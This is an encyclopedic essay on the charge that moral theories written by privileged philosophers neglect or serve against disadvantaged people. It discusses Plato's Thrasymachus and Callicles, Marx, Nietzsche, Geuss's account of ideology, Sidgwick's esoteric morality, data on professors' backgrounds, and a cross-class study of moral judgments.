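# Whose interests a moral theory serves: the charge that ethics written by and for elites neglects ordinary and disadvantaged people

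## What the charge says

Moral theories are general accounts of how people ought to live and treat one another, and most of their authors have meant them to hold for everyone. A long line of critics has doubted that they do. These critics point out that philosophers have mostly come from a small and comfortable part of society. They argue that ethics written from that position may overlook the lives of poor, enslaved, female or otherwise disadvantaged people, or even help to keep them disadvantaged. Feminist, Marxist and anti-racist writers have given this charge its modern forms, but the suspicion behind it is much older, and its two most famous early versions reach opposite conclusions.

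### Two accusations in Plato

In Book I of Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), a dialogue written in Athens in the fourth century BCE, the rhetorician Thrasymachus answers Socrates' questions about justice by saying that the just is "the advantage of the stronger". He argues that every government makes laws to its own advantage, so a democracy makes democratic laws and a tyranny autocratic ones. Each then tells its subjects that obedience is just and punishes whoever disobeys as a wrongdoer.

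Socrates replies that rulers sometimes mistakenly order what harms them, and if obedience is just, it is then just to act against the advantage of the stronger. Thrasymachus answers that a ruler in the strict sense never errs, just as a doctor who misjudges a case is not, in that moment, acting as a doctor. Socrates responds that a doctor in the strict sense works for the patient's benefit, so a ruler in the strict sense works for the benefit of the ruled. Thrasymachus finds this childish. He says that shepherds fatten sheep for the good of their masters and themselves, and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way, so the just person who obeys them serves "the other fellow's good".

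Scholars still disagree about whether Thrasymachus has a consistent definition of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, he is better read as debunking justice than as defining it. He takes for granted the ordinary idea that justice means obeying the law and not grabbing more than one's share, then points out who gains from such behavior and who promotes talk of justice. On this reading, Socrates never really answers the accusation that rulers everywhere abuse the language of justice for their own benefit, even in the later arguments of the *Republic*. But he does weaken its underlying assumption that one person's gain must be another's loss. For example, a doctor who cures a patient makes nobody else sicker. A moral rule can therefore benefit both the powerful and everyone else, so an accuser has to show more than that the powerful benefit.

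Callicles, an aristocrat with political ambitions, makes the reverse accusation in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation). In his view, the weak, who outnumber the strong, make laws and hand out praise and blame in their own interest. They call it unjust to want more than one's neighbor because equality benefits inferior people. By nature, he thinks, the better ought to have more than the worse. Socrates objects that if the many can use law to hold down the gifted few, then the many are the stronger. Callicles has to retreat and explain that by strength he meant intelligence and courage.

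The objection also shows how close the two accusations are. Thrasymachus counted democracy among his cases, and in a democracy the poor majority rules. He and Callicles could agree on the facts about a city like Athens and differ only over whom to call strong. Anyone who claims that moral rules serve the people who make them therefore still has to find out who made the rules and who gains. Nietzsche later argued along Callicles' lines and Marx along lines closer to Thrasymachus's, which the modern charge mostly follows.

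Callicles also directs the charge at philosophers. He suggests that Socrates' doctrines are self-serving and express Socrates' attachment to his own way of life, and that Socrates would have to give up philosophy to see the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callicles is the first voice within philosophy to raise the possibility that philosophy hides some truths from those who practice it.

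### The theories under suspicion

Modern critics usually have utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue ethics in mind. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with everyone's happiness counting equally. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, hold that an action is wrong if a rational person could not will everyone to act on the principle behind it. Virtue ethicists, who usually take Aristotle as their model, ask which character traits make a human life a good one and what a person with those traits would do.

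Contract theorists hold that moral or political principles bind people because people would agree to them under suitable conditions. In the best-known modern version, the American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of justice for their own society from an "original position". A "veil of ignorance" hides from each of them their sex, race, age, talents, handicaps and moral or religious outlook, so that nobody can choose principles to suit their own case. Whether philosophers can set aside their own position in this way is disputed.

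Philosophers test all these theories largely against moral intuitions, which are judgments about cases or principles that seem true before anyone has argued for them. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought some of these judgments were self-evident, such as the judgment that we have a duty to keep promises unless a stronger duty overrides it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, Ross held that merely understanding these propositions justifies believing them, "at least in the best people". A critic of elites would probably object to that qualification.

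A more common procedure today is Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about particular actions with the general principles they accept, and revises one or the other wherever they conflict, until all of them fit together. Rawls did not suggest that anyone had reached this state or would reach it; beliefs are more justified the closer they come to it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects to every method of this kind that, however coherent a set of beliefs is, other equally coherent sets contradict it. The objection is especially strong if the people adjusting their beliefs all live in similar circumstances, because they could make their judgments fit together without discovering what they have all failed to notice.

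### Four claims

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the modern charge in its account of feminist work on moral knowledge. The argument is that socially privileged white men developed the traditional assumptions and methods, so those methods are likely to be narrow and biased even where they look impartial. The article also cites the French novelist Anatole France, who in 1894 ironically praised the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread.

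Remarks like these contain several accusations at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The claim of narrow authorship is that people from a small, privileged part of society made the theory. Biographical facts can settle this.
- The claim of a default person is that the theory takes the situation of privileged people as the normal human case. To check it, one has to read the theory closely and ask whom its examples and assumptions fit.
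- The claim of neglect is that the theory leaves out morally relevant facts about ordinary or disadvantaged lives. Here a critic needs to know those lives, and also needs an argument that the missing facts matter morally.
- The claim of service is that the theory's acceptance benefits the privileged. This is a claim about causes and effects in society, and the text of the theory alone cannot establish it.

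In France's joke all four seem to be true at once, which helps to explain why people confuse them. The legislators presumably had beds. Their ban treats a person with a bed as the normal case, ignores that only the poor have any reason to sleep under a bridge, and keeps the bridges pleasant for everyone else. In other cases the four are not all true.

### Where the claims come apart

Epictetus, who lived from the 50s CE to about 135, was for part of his life the slave of an important administrator at the emperor Nero's court. After gaining his freedom he taught Stoic philosophy, first at Rome and then at his own school in northwest Greece. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus*, he held that the only thing ultimately worth having is a good condition of one's own capacity to choose. He classed the body, possessions, reputation and the success of one's projects as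 "externals", which he thought could not be good or bad in themselves.

Marcus Aurelius ruled the Roman Empire from 161 to 180 and wrote his *Meditations* as notes to himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius*, he too believed that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, and that wealth, poverty, sickness and fame make no difference to happiness. He also believed that all rational beings are fellow citizens of one cosmic city. Marcus never studied under Epictetus, but he read him with such admiration that he considered himself a follower.

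Epictetus, a former slave, and Marcus Aurelius, an emperor, held much the same ethics, so an author's rank does not fix the content of a theory. The fact that a privileged man wrote a theory therefore does not show that only a privileged man would believe it. The example does not show that social position has no influence on moral thought, because the two men did not reach their views independently. Marcus learned from Epictetus, and both drew on Stoics of the third century BCE.

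Epictetus had been a slave, but his doctrine is still open to the claim of service. A slave-owner may find it very convenient for slaves to believe that poverty and bondage cannot make a life bad. Epictetus also taught that other people's bad choices are externals and that anger at them is a mistake. Marcus turned this lesson into ten remedies for his own anger, a failing that does far more damage in an emperor than in his subjects. The teaching that restrains a ruler's use of power may also encourage a slave to put up with that power. A moral doctrine can benefit different people depending on who acts on it, so a critic who makes the claim of service has to say whose acceptance of the doctrine is in question.

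*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) is the opposite kind of case. In it, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote about the nine million refugees whom poverty, a cyclone and civil war had left destitute in East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. He denied that distance makes any moral difference or that the obligation shrinks because millions of others could also help.

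"Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argues that money spent on clothes just to look well dressed ought to go to famine relief, and that giving it is a duty rather than a kindness. On the strong form of its principle, people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would prevent in Bengal. An academic in a rich country wrote the paper for other academics, yet affluent people who acted on its argument would lose most of what makes them affluent. A moral theory written by and for elites therefore does not necessarily serve their interests.

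Singer raised a similar suspicion about ordinary morality. He observed that a society needs rules against killing and stealing to survive but does not need to help outsiders, and that this may explain why people call famine relief charity rather than a duty. He added that explaining this distinction does not justify it.

A critic could still press the other two claims against Singer. The "we" of the article is a person with money to spare, and the refugees appear as people who need rescuing. When Singer considers how donors can know what will help a distant stranger, he relies on "expert observers and supervisors" from relief organizations. He doesn't draw on what the refugees know about their own situation. This may be a real fault or a reasonable omission in a short article addressed to the rich, but pointing out how much the theory costs the rich does not answer the criticism.

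### Three senses of "universal"

When philosophers call a moral theory universal, they may mean that it applies to everyone (universality of scope), that it can be justified to everyone (universality of justification), or that it draws on everyone's experience (universality of source). Singer's principle is about as universal in scope as a principle can be, since it applies equally to a neighbor's child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away, but it draws on a much narrower range of experience.

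Narrow authorship alone casts doubt only on a theory's universality of source, and authors can answer that doubt by learning from people unlike themselves. Neglect threatens the theory's justification to the people whose circumstances it leaves out, because they have a good reason to reject it. Assuming a default person has the same effect, and it can also narrow the theory's scope. If a theorist defines a moral person by traits that the privileged find easiest to display, such as independence from other people's care, the theory may exclude people without those traits altogether.

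Whose interests a moral theory serves bears on whether it is justified, but only given a further premise. As the example of Socrates' doctor showed, benefiting one party need not harm another. The objection has force when what benefits the privileged harms others, or when that benefit best explains why anyone believes the theory.

Callicles rejected universality of scope, since he thought that the strong and the weak should live by different standards. Most modern critics depend on it, because complaining that a theory ignores servants or the unemployed makes sense only if they count as much as anybody else. Critics who also attack impartiality, the ideal of judging without favor to any person or group, seem to reject it for not being impartial, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes as an apparent paradox. Marxists who call the standard of impartiality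 biased against workers face the same paradox. Distinguishing the senses of "universal" removes part of the problem. A critic who believes that everyone matters equally can, on that basis, consistently object that a supposedly impartial standard has a narrow source and a poor justification. Someone who gives up impartiality altogether still needs another account of why a bias toward men or employers is a fault.

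## Whether a theory's origins or beneficiaries count against it

Showing that privileged people wrote a moral theory and gain when others accept it does not by itself show that the theory is mistaken, or that nobody has good reason to believe it. Two nineteenth-century accounts of the origins of morality, one by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels and the other by Friedrich Nietzsche, have made that inference look natural.

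### Ruling ideas and the revolt of the weak

In *The German Ideology*, written in the mid-1840s, Marx and Engels argue that the dominant ideas of any period are those of its ruling class. Whoever controls material production also controls "the means of mental production", so people without such means mostly absorb ideas that others produce. In one of their examples, a king, an aristocracy and a rising class of capital owners (the bourgeoisie) compete for power and none can win outright. The separation of powers then becomes the prevailing doctrine, and its supporters present it as an eternal law.

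Marx and Engels describe a division of labor within the ruling class, not a conspiracy. Some members work as thinkers and perfect the class's illusions about itself, while the others are too busy running things to do so. The two groups may even quarrel, until something threatens the class as a whole.

A class that wants to take power also has to present its own interest as everybody's. Marx and Engels say this is why ideas become more abstract and universal, from the honor and loyalty of the aristocratic age to the freedom and equality of the bourgeois one. Marx wrote in the margin that the illusion of common interests is true at the beginning. Before a class rules, they argue, its interest really does overlap with that of the other classes under the old rulers. The French bourgeoisie's victory over the aristocracy, for example, let many workers rise, although only by becoming bourgeois themselves.

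This is a better explanation of why some ideas circulate widely than of why people believe them. A man who owns every newspaper in a town can't make his readers agree with him. According to Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, the English radical William Benbow had argued in 1832 that the people submitted because they did not know their own worth and power, and that the ruling classes encouraged this ignorance because they benefited from it. The thinkers Marx and Engels describe, by contrast, seem to believe the illusions they spread. *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three accounts of ideology in Marx, including the one in the "ruling ideas" passage, and argues that he worked out none of them in detail.

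Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) reverses the charge by tracing a morality to the powerless. In its first essay, warrior aristocrats invent the word "good" to describe themselves. By "bad" they mean little more than common or low, and Nietzsche notes that the German word for "bad" is related to one for "plain". The people they dominate cannot take revenge in action, so they take it in their values. They call the powerful "evil" and themselves "good", and they treat their weakness as a merit, so that being unable to retaliate becomes forgiveness. Nietzsche called this the slave revolt in morality and placed it in ancient Judaism and Christianity. He compared the weak to lambs who blame birds of prey for carrying them off, as though a strong creature were free not to act strongly.

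Nietzsche's evidence consists largely of word histories and bold psychological guesses, so historians have little reason to accept the story as it stands. It also mirrors Marx less closely than it first appears to, because the priests who lead the revolt are themselves a high-ranking group and rivals of the warriors. But it creates a problem for the modern charge, because compassion and equality, the values that critics of elite ethics appeal to, have discreditable origins too on his account. Nietzsche did not think that this settled their worth. In a section he added to *The Gay Science* in the same year, he wrote that even if a morality had grown out of an error, discovering the error would have no bearing on the question of its value.

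### Geuss on what makes a belief ideological

Readers of Marx use "ideology" for a distorted body of beliefs that helps keep unjust social relations in place. In a chapter of *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), reprinted in Terry Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes three grounds on which critics call a set of beliefs and attitudes ideological.

- **Epistemic.** Something is wrong with the beliefs as beliefs. People may take a social arrangement for a natural one, or one group's interest for the general interest. They may also fail to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling, as when employers treat a group as lazy and unreliable until its members become so.
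- **Functional.** The beliefs support or justify domination, whether or not they are false.
- **Genetic.** The beliefs have a tainted origin, for instance in the experience of one class or in motives that the believers could not admit to.

The charge that a moral theory serves elites is a functional criticism, the charge that it was written by a narrow group is a genetic one, and the charge that it assumes a default person is an epistemic one. Many critics combine these grounds. According to Karen Ng's *Social freedom as ideology* (2019), for example, Charles Mills calls much of political philosophy ideological because its idealizations distort society in ways that favor dominant groups.

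Geuss limits what a functional criticism can prove. A belief can support a regime without justifying it. The belief that a ruling class is ruthless and resistance futile may keep that class in power, but nobody could use it to show that the class deserves power. Some restraint on what people want is also legitimate in any society, so a critic has to argue that an arrangement is unjust before a belief's support for it counts against the belief. Even then, the harm a belief does may be a reason to stop spreading it, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Geuss suggests that a harmful belief is a delusion only if the people who hold it would give it up on learning what it does.

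Later writers often tie the function of ideas to their origin. On the functionalist views that Buchanan and Levinson (2024) survey in *Theories of Ideology*, ideologies exist because they support unjust orders, which is a claim about causes as well as effects. Marxists disagree about whether Marx made this causal claim. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, takes him to mean that ideological ideas serve class interests, wherever they came from. On that reading, who first thought of an idea is mostly irrelevant.

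### The debunking argument

A critic who wants to judge a moral theory by its origins can use what philosophers call a debunking argument, which runs as follows.

1. People hold the theory because it suits their position in society.
2. Beliefs that arise in this way do not track moral truth: people would hold them whether or not they were true.
3. So the fact that people hold the theory gives no reason to believe it.

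The traditional objection to judging a theory by its origins is that this commits the genetic fallacy. A formula that came to a chemist in a dream can still be correct. As Geuss puts the usual view, we have to separate the context in which someone discovers an idea from the context in which they justify it. An unsavory history might make us examine a belief more carefully, but he does not think it is in itself a good reason to reject it.

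The argument above survives this objection because it concludes only that people's confidence in the theory is not evidence for it, and the theory may still be true. A stopped clock may show the right time, but it is not evidence of the time. Likewise, a slaveholder's confidence that slavery is just is not evidence that it is, if he would have been confident either way.

If a chemist gets the idea for a formula from a dream, its origin hardly matters, because experiments can support it. Moral philosophers are in a worse position because they rely so heavily on intuitions. If social position shaped both a theory and the intuitions its supporters cite for it, the theory's origins undermine its justification as well as its discovery. Much therefore depends on whether the theory also has support from people or arguments that this influence has not reached.

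Geuss tentatively suggests a way that an outlook's origins could show it to be delusive, without relying on whether those origins track the truth. Suppose that someone's only reason for accepting an outlook is a motive they could not acknowledge, such as wanting to feel superior. Once they recognize the motive, they also see that they have no reason to accept the outlook. By contrast, a person who does good deeds out of vanity can discover the vanity and still see that the deeds are right. Geuss allows that one might doubt whether pure cases of the first kind exist. It is hard to believe that any major moral theory is one, since even a Kantian with self-serving motives can usually give some reason for the theory that does not mention himself.

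### Whether the premises hold

Showing that a theory suits the people who hold it does not show that they hold it for that reason, though critics often assume it does. People also hold convenient beliefs on good evidence, and a group's own thinkers can harm its interests. Jon Elster, in an essay that Eagleton also reprints, mentions George Fitzhugh, who in 1857 defended slavery in the American South with arguments that may have hurt the cause more than they helped it.

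To support the premise, a critic needs to explain how a theory's benefits lead people to believe it. Elster's notes include an example from the Norwegian scholar Tove Stang Dahl. French and Italian schools of criminology once competed, and Elster considers both scientifically worthless. The Italian school lost because it was too deterministic for the judges and prison experts whose cooperation it needed. Punishment makes little sense to people who think criminals have no free will. Nobody needed to be insincere for this to happen. Scholars proposed theories for various reasons, and the people with the power to adopt one picked the one that suited their work. A moral theory could become dominant in the same way even if its inventor had no stake in it. The premise may therefore be true of the institutions that teach a theory but not of its author.

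The premise that such beliefs do not track truth is harder to assess, because interest sometimes leads people toward the truth. Tenants have a strong interest in noticing when a landlord is cheating them, so they are likely to notice. By Marx and Engels' own account, the bourgeoisie's interest led it to attack aristocratic privilege, and most people now think it was right to do so. An interested belief therefore becomes suspect where the believer's interest favors a false moral belief, and nobody can identify those cases without relying on some moral beliefs. A critic who says that factory owners' views about wages fail to track justice has already assumed something about just wages. The argument is not circular as long as the owners' defenders also accept that assumption, but facts about society alone cannot debunk the owners' views.

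The conclusion follows only for people whose beliefs the process explains. If people who are disadvantaged by a theory also accept it, their agreement looks like independent evidence for it. But on Marx and Engels's view, they may have got the theory from those who benefit from it. In that case their agreement adds little, much as ten newspapers that copy the same report are no better evidence than one. It therefore matters whether disadvantaged people reached the view themselves, or kept it after hearing alternatives.

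### Turning the argument on the critic

If social position explains moral belief, it presumably explains the critic's beliefs too. Eagleton finds this problem at the start of the study of ideology. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who coined the word "ideology" during the French Revolution, wanted a science that would trace ideas to their material conditions, but he and his followers exempted their own reason. Eagleton suggests that their supposedly timeless reason may have been the thinking of a newly dominant class.

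Modern theorists mostly accept that they have no vantage point outside their society. Karen Ng (2025), following Geuss, describes the criticism of ideology as part of the society it criticizes. Eagleton thinks such criticism can still be radical, because critics can work from contradictions inside a culture, for instance by pointing out that a society which professes equality denies it to its servants. This answers the complaint that a critic would need an outside vantage point, but it does not by itself show that the critic's judgments are reliable. A professor may earn a reputation by attacking elite philosophy, and Nietzsche would look for resentment in the attack. If we discard every moral belief that suits the person who holds it, we have to discard the professor's as well.

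The better reply is that debunking can be selective. The argument applies to a belief only if there is evidence that a distorting influence produced it and it lacks independent support. A slaveholder's belief that bondage is good for the people he owns meets both conditions. His belief that it is wrong to torture children for fun does not, since people in every position share it and it brings him no special advantage. A selective critic can reject the defense of slavery partly by appealing to the slaveholder's other beliefs.

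A critic who challenges beliefs selectively, though, needs evidence for each one and has to accept the same treatment. The critic also cannot take "interest" to mean only money. As Callicles saw, philosophers have interests of their own, and they may well overrate reflection because they are good at it. A belief is not necessarily true because it goes against its holder's interests. Singer's argument for giving to famine relief gains some credibility because affluent people do not want to hear it, but zealots have also sacrificed a great deal for false ideas.

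### One work ethic, two sets of beneficiaries

In *Hijacked* (2023), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a detailed history of how the Puritan work ethic came to serve different interests. Puritan ministers in seventeenth-century England taught that everyone has a duty to work diligently at a useful calling, to save, and to waste neither time nor money. Employers would find these habits convenient in their workers, but the ministers applied the duty to the rich as well. They condemned idle landlords and people who grew wealthy by exploiting others, and they told employers to pay fairly.

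Anderson argues that this ethic split in two around the time of the Industrial Revolution. The conservative version, which she finds in Thomas Malthus among others, placed the duties mainly on workers and treated poverty as a sign of vice. English lawmakers acted on that view in 1834 by setting out to make relief for the poor harsher than the worst-paid work. The progressive version, which she traces through Adam Smith, John Stuart Mill and Marx, held that workers deserve the fruits of their work and that the idlers worth worrying about are people who live off what others produce. She sees the economic policies of recent decades as a revival of the conservative version.

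The case for free markets has a similar history. In an interview with Nathan J. Robinson, *Professor Elizabeth Anderson on Workplace Democracy and Feminist Philosophy*, Anderson said that it was once an egalitarian argument. The early United States government gave land to white settlers who would farm it, so many of them could expect to work for themselves. Excluding everyone else limited how egalitarian this was. Industrial economies of scale then wiped out small producers, and most people became employees. Repeating the old argument word for word could now mostly benefit large firms.

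Criticizing the work ethic for its origins is of little use here, since both versions have the same ones. The charge that it serves particular interests is more useful, but only if a critic specifies a version and a period. One might object that Anderson is describing two different ethics that share a vocabulary. Even then, the conservative one has a specific weakness, its assumption that poor people are poor because they are idle. A critic can check that assumption against the facts about wages and unemployment without asking whom it benefits. Knowing whom it benefits may still help explain why so many comfortable people never checked it.

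### A morality for the enlightened few

In Anderson's history, circumstances led a moral doctrine to serve the powerful. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a morality that would deliberately give some people knowledge it kept from others. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought that breaking a rule is right when it produces more happiness overall. He also thought that ordinary people's firm attachment to rules such as truthfulness does a great deal of good, and that it might weaken if everyone knew about the justified exceptions. He concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Some doctrines, he wrote, might be best confined to an "enlightened few". By the same reasoning, he said that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret.

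Sidgwick put several limits on the idea. He thought that a conscientious person could rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm. He wanted a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, where he thought secrecy would be unnecessary. He also judged that professions that relax a general moral rule for their own members have mostly done so for individual convenience, not for the good of the community.

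The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. He pictured administrators who manage a population through rules while keeping the real reasons to themselves. The administrators may sincerely count every subject's happiness equally, so the theory remains universal in scope. But its justification is not universal, because the governed never hear the reasons and so cannot dispute them. Sidgwick defines his few by intellect and character, not class, but in practice somebody has to decide who qualifies, and members of a governing elite are apt to choose themselves.

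The debunking argument also has force here. A person who concludes "this rule is good for the public, but I may break it quietly" has reached a convenient belief, and secrecy prevents others from checking it. Sidgwick's remark about the professions suggests he knew how such beliefs tend to arise.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick. They accept that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results, sometimes makes it right to do secretly what one should not do or recommend in public. They argue that admitting this helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of its implications. On one reading, their argument is that disapproval of secret rule-breaking is a useful feeling, which people would have even when the secret act was right. Sidgwick himself gave such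 an explanation, arguing that society can only discourage bad conduct it knows about and that concealment damages a person's habits of honesty.

That is itself a selective debunking argument, one that appeals to usefulness instead of class interest, and it faces the same test. Someone who thinks that deceiving people wrongs them will say that the feeling detects the wrong. The feeling's usefulness is compatible with both explanations. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to children and use in justifying their conduct to one another, a requirement that Rawls traced back to Kant. They disagree over whether openness is part of what makes a rule a moral rule, or only a policy that usually has good results.

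In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of understating to the public what his theory demands, so as not to discourage donors. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer did propose that financially comfortable people give roughly 5 percent of their income to fight poverty, far less than his strong principle of 1972 would require. But he explained in the book that a modest standard might raise more money than a demanding one, so he did not hide his reason from readers. If he is right, the lower standard, which seems to favor the rich, also benefits the poor. Donation records could show whether it does raise more money.

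## How narrow the social base is, and whether moral judgments vary with class

Social scientists have evidence relevant to both the claim of narrow authorship and the debunking argument, but they know more about professors in general than about philosophers.

### Where professors come from

For *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (2022), Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues surveyed 7,204 tenured and tenure-track American professors in eight disciplines across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The professors were up to 25 times more likely than other Americans to have a parent with a PhD, and the rate nearly doubled at prestigious universities. According to the trade news site Higher Ed Dive, about 22 percent of the professors had a parent with a doctorate, compared with less than 1 percent of American adults, and 52 percent had a parent with at least a master's degree, compared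 with about 7 percent.

The income gap is much smaller. Higher Ed Dive reports that the professors' median childhood household income, estimated from the zip codes where they grew up, was about 23 percent above the median for all zip codes. Their childhoods were comfortable but not usually rich, and professors stand out mainly for coming from highly educated families.

Professors used to come from wealthier families. According to *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, about half of American academics from 1900 to 1969 came from the richest fifth of families and fewer than 5 percent from the poorest fifth. That period includes the early career of John Rawls and the training of many philosophers whose work students still read.

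These figures are not specific to philosophy, and fields differ. Morgan and colleagues found that 18.8 percent of sociologists had a parent with a PhD, compared with 24.1 percent of physicists and astronomers. But philosophy would have to be very unlike the other disciplines to resemble the general population. Philosophers may even come from more privileged families than other academics, since students from poorer families seem more likely to choose subjects they regard as practical, such as engineering and education, over the humanities. Jaggar and Tobin (2024) write in *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?* that academic philosophers tend to come from privileged classes in the United States, and that the same is broadly true in other English-speaking countries. Men and white people are also overrepresented in philosophy departments there.

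Recruiting more widely would only partly change this. A professor whose parents cleaned offices may remember what that life was like, but she now has a professor's salary, colleagues and habits. Most studies of class and moral judgment measure people's current class, so they are relevant to her as well as to a professor whose parent was a professor.

### Whose intuitions count

Philosophers' social origins matter mainly because philosophers rely heavily on intuitions. Jaggar and Tobin examine three ways philosophers have decided which intuitions to trust, and argue that each goes wrong in an unequal society.

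The simplest method is to trust whatever seems self-evident. The economist John Maynard Keynes described how his friend, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, did this in conversation. When Moore disagreed with a remark, he would gasp, stare with his mouth open and shake his head so hard that his hair shook, as if either he or the speaker must be mad. Keynes wrote that victory went to whoever could speak with "the greatest appearance of clear, undoubting conviction".

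Elizabeth Anderson points out that Moore's views about what is good in life differed from those of many other people, who value meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom. She attributes this to his consulting a small circle of friends and not, for instance, the servants. She also thinks that people from privileged classes are more likely to be confident in their own sense of right and wrong. If so, a method that gives more weight to confident intuitions will favor theirs, even when nobody intends it to.

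Philosophers also look for consistency, usually by comparing a disputed case with an imaginary one. In her defense of abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, she argued, a woman may end a pregnancy she did not intend. The person who invents such a case decides which details matter, and may leave out something that others would consider crucial. Scott Wisor objects that Singer's comparison of the global poor to a drowning child leaves out their institutions, their politics and their own plans for escaping poverty.

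The third approach is to claim expertise. Some philosophers argue that we should trust their intuitions over other people's, as we trust a physicist's about physics. Jaggar and Tobin reply with the example of Hastings Rashdall, a distinguished Oxford utilitarian who thought that probably nobody would hesitate to agree that the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people must be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white men could have a higher life. They also cite experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments at least as much as other people's. The comparison with physics is also weak, because experiments can test a physicist's hunches, whatever their source.

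Jaggar and Tobin think nobody could reason about morality without intuitions, so they do not want philosophers to give them up. They regard intuitions as starting points that become reliable evidence only after discussion in which everyone affected has a fair chance to speak. Such discussion would be a sensible precaution in any case, but how urgent it is depends on how much intuitions differ by social position. It matters less if cleaners and professors mostly agree about what is wrong, because philosophers would then miss little by consulting only professors.

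### Harmless offenses in three cities

The most striking evidence that moral judgments vary with class comes from an experiment in Brazil and the United States. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) tested the view, then influential in psychology, that people everywhere treat an act as a moral issue only if it involves harm, rights or justice. Participants heard stories about acts that would offend many people but seemed to harm nobody. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In others, a woman cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a son breaks a promise to visit his dead mother's grave, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

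The researchers interviewed 360 people in twelve groups of 30. In each of three cities they chose a higher and a lower social class, and within each class a group of adults aged 19 to 26 and a group of children aged 10 to 12. The cities were Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its wealthier south; and Philadelphia. The higher-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults in Recife attended a night school for people with no more than eight years of education. In Philadelphia the researchers recruited people passing a McDonald's in a poor, mostly Black neighborhood near the University of Pennsylvania. In Porto Alegre they did what Anderson says Moore failed to do, and recruited the maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the students' homes.

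After each story, interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. Someone who replied that one country had a bad custom was treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just as a breach of local manners. The table shows how often people gave that reply, averaged over the stories.

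| City | Lower-class adults | Higher-class adults | Lower-class children | Higher-class children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% | 93% | 82% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% | 86% | 58% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% | 72% | 25% |

Among adults, the average gap between the classes was more than 40 percentage points. No two cities differed by more than about 10 points, and the difference between cities was not statistically significant. The question about stopping or punishing the person produced a similar pattern. In Philadelphia, 80 percent of the lower-class adults thought someone should stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10 percent of the students. The children's answers also differed by class, but they differed even more by city. The comparison between the Philadelphia children is slightly uneven, because the city's board of education refused to let public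 school pupils hear the kissing story and the researchers substituted another. The effects of class and city remained when they left that story out.

The classes disagreed about whether an act can be wrong when it merely disgusts people or shows disrespect, but they largely agreed about an act that hurt someone. In a comparison story, a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, and at least three-quarters of the adults in every group said that someone should stop or punish her.

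Haidt and colleagues noted that the students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their own poorer neighbors. They warned psychologists that comparing students from different countries would exaggerate how much the world agrees about morality. The same applies to philosophers. A philosopher in Philadelphia might find that colleagues abroad share an intuition and conclude that it is universal, without having asked any of the poorer people living nearby.

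The groups differed in more than class. All of the higher-class participants in Philadelphia were white and all of the lower-class ones were Black, and the groups also differed in religion and schooling. Race cannot explain the whole pattern, because every participant in Porto Alegre was white and the gap there was still large. But the study cannot show whether income, education or something else produced it. Every higher-class adult was also a student, and the researchers mention some evidence that students' moral views broaden after they leave university. This limits how far the results apply to wealthy people in general, although the students are a fairly good stand-in for academics, who remain at university.

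### Whether anybody was hurt

The researchers concluded that the students had a morality based on harm, and that the lower-class groups condemned some acts they considered harmless. The researchers had asked about harm to rule out the simpler explanation that poorer people condemned more because they saw more victims. Adults of both classes named a victim about equally often. The class gap also remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a person called the act both harmless and bothersome.

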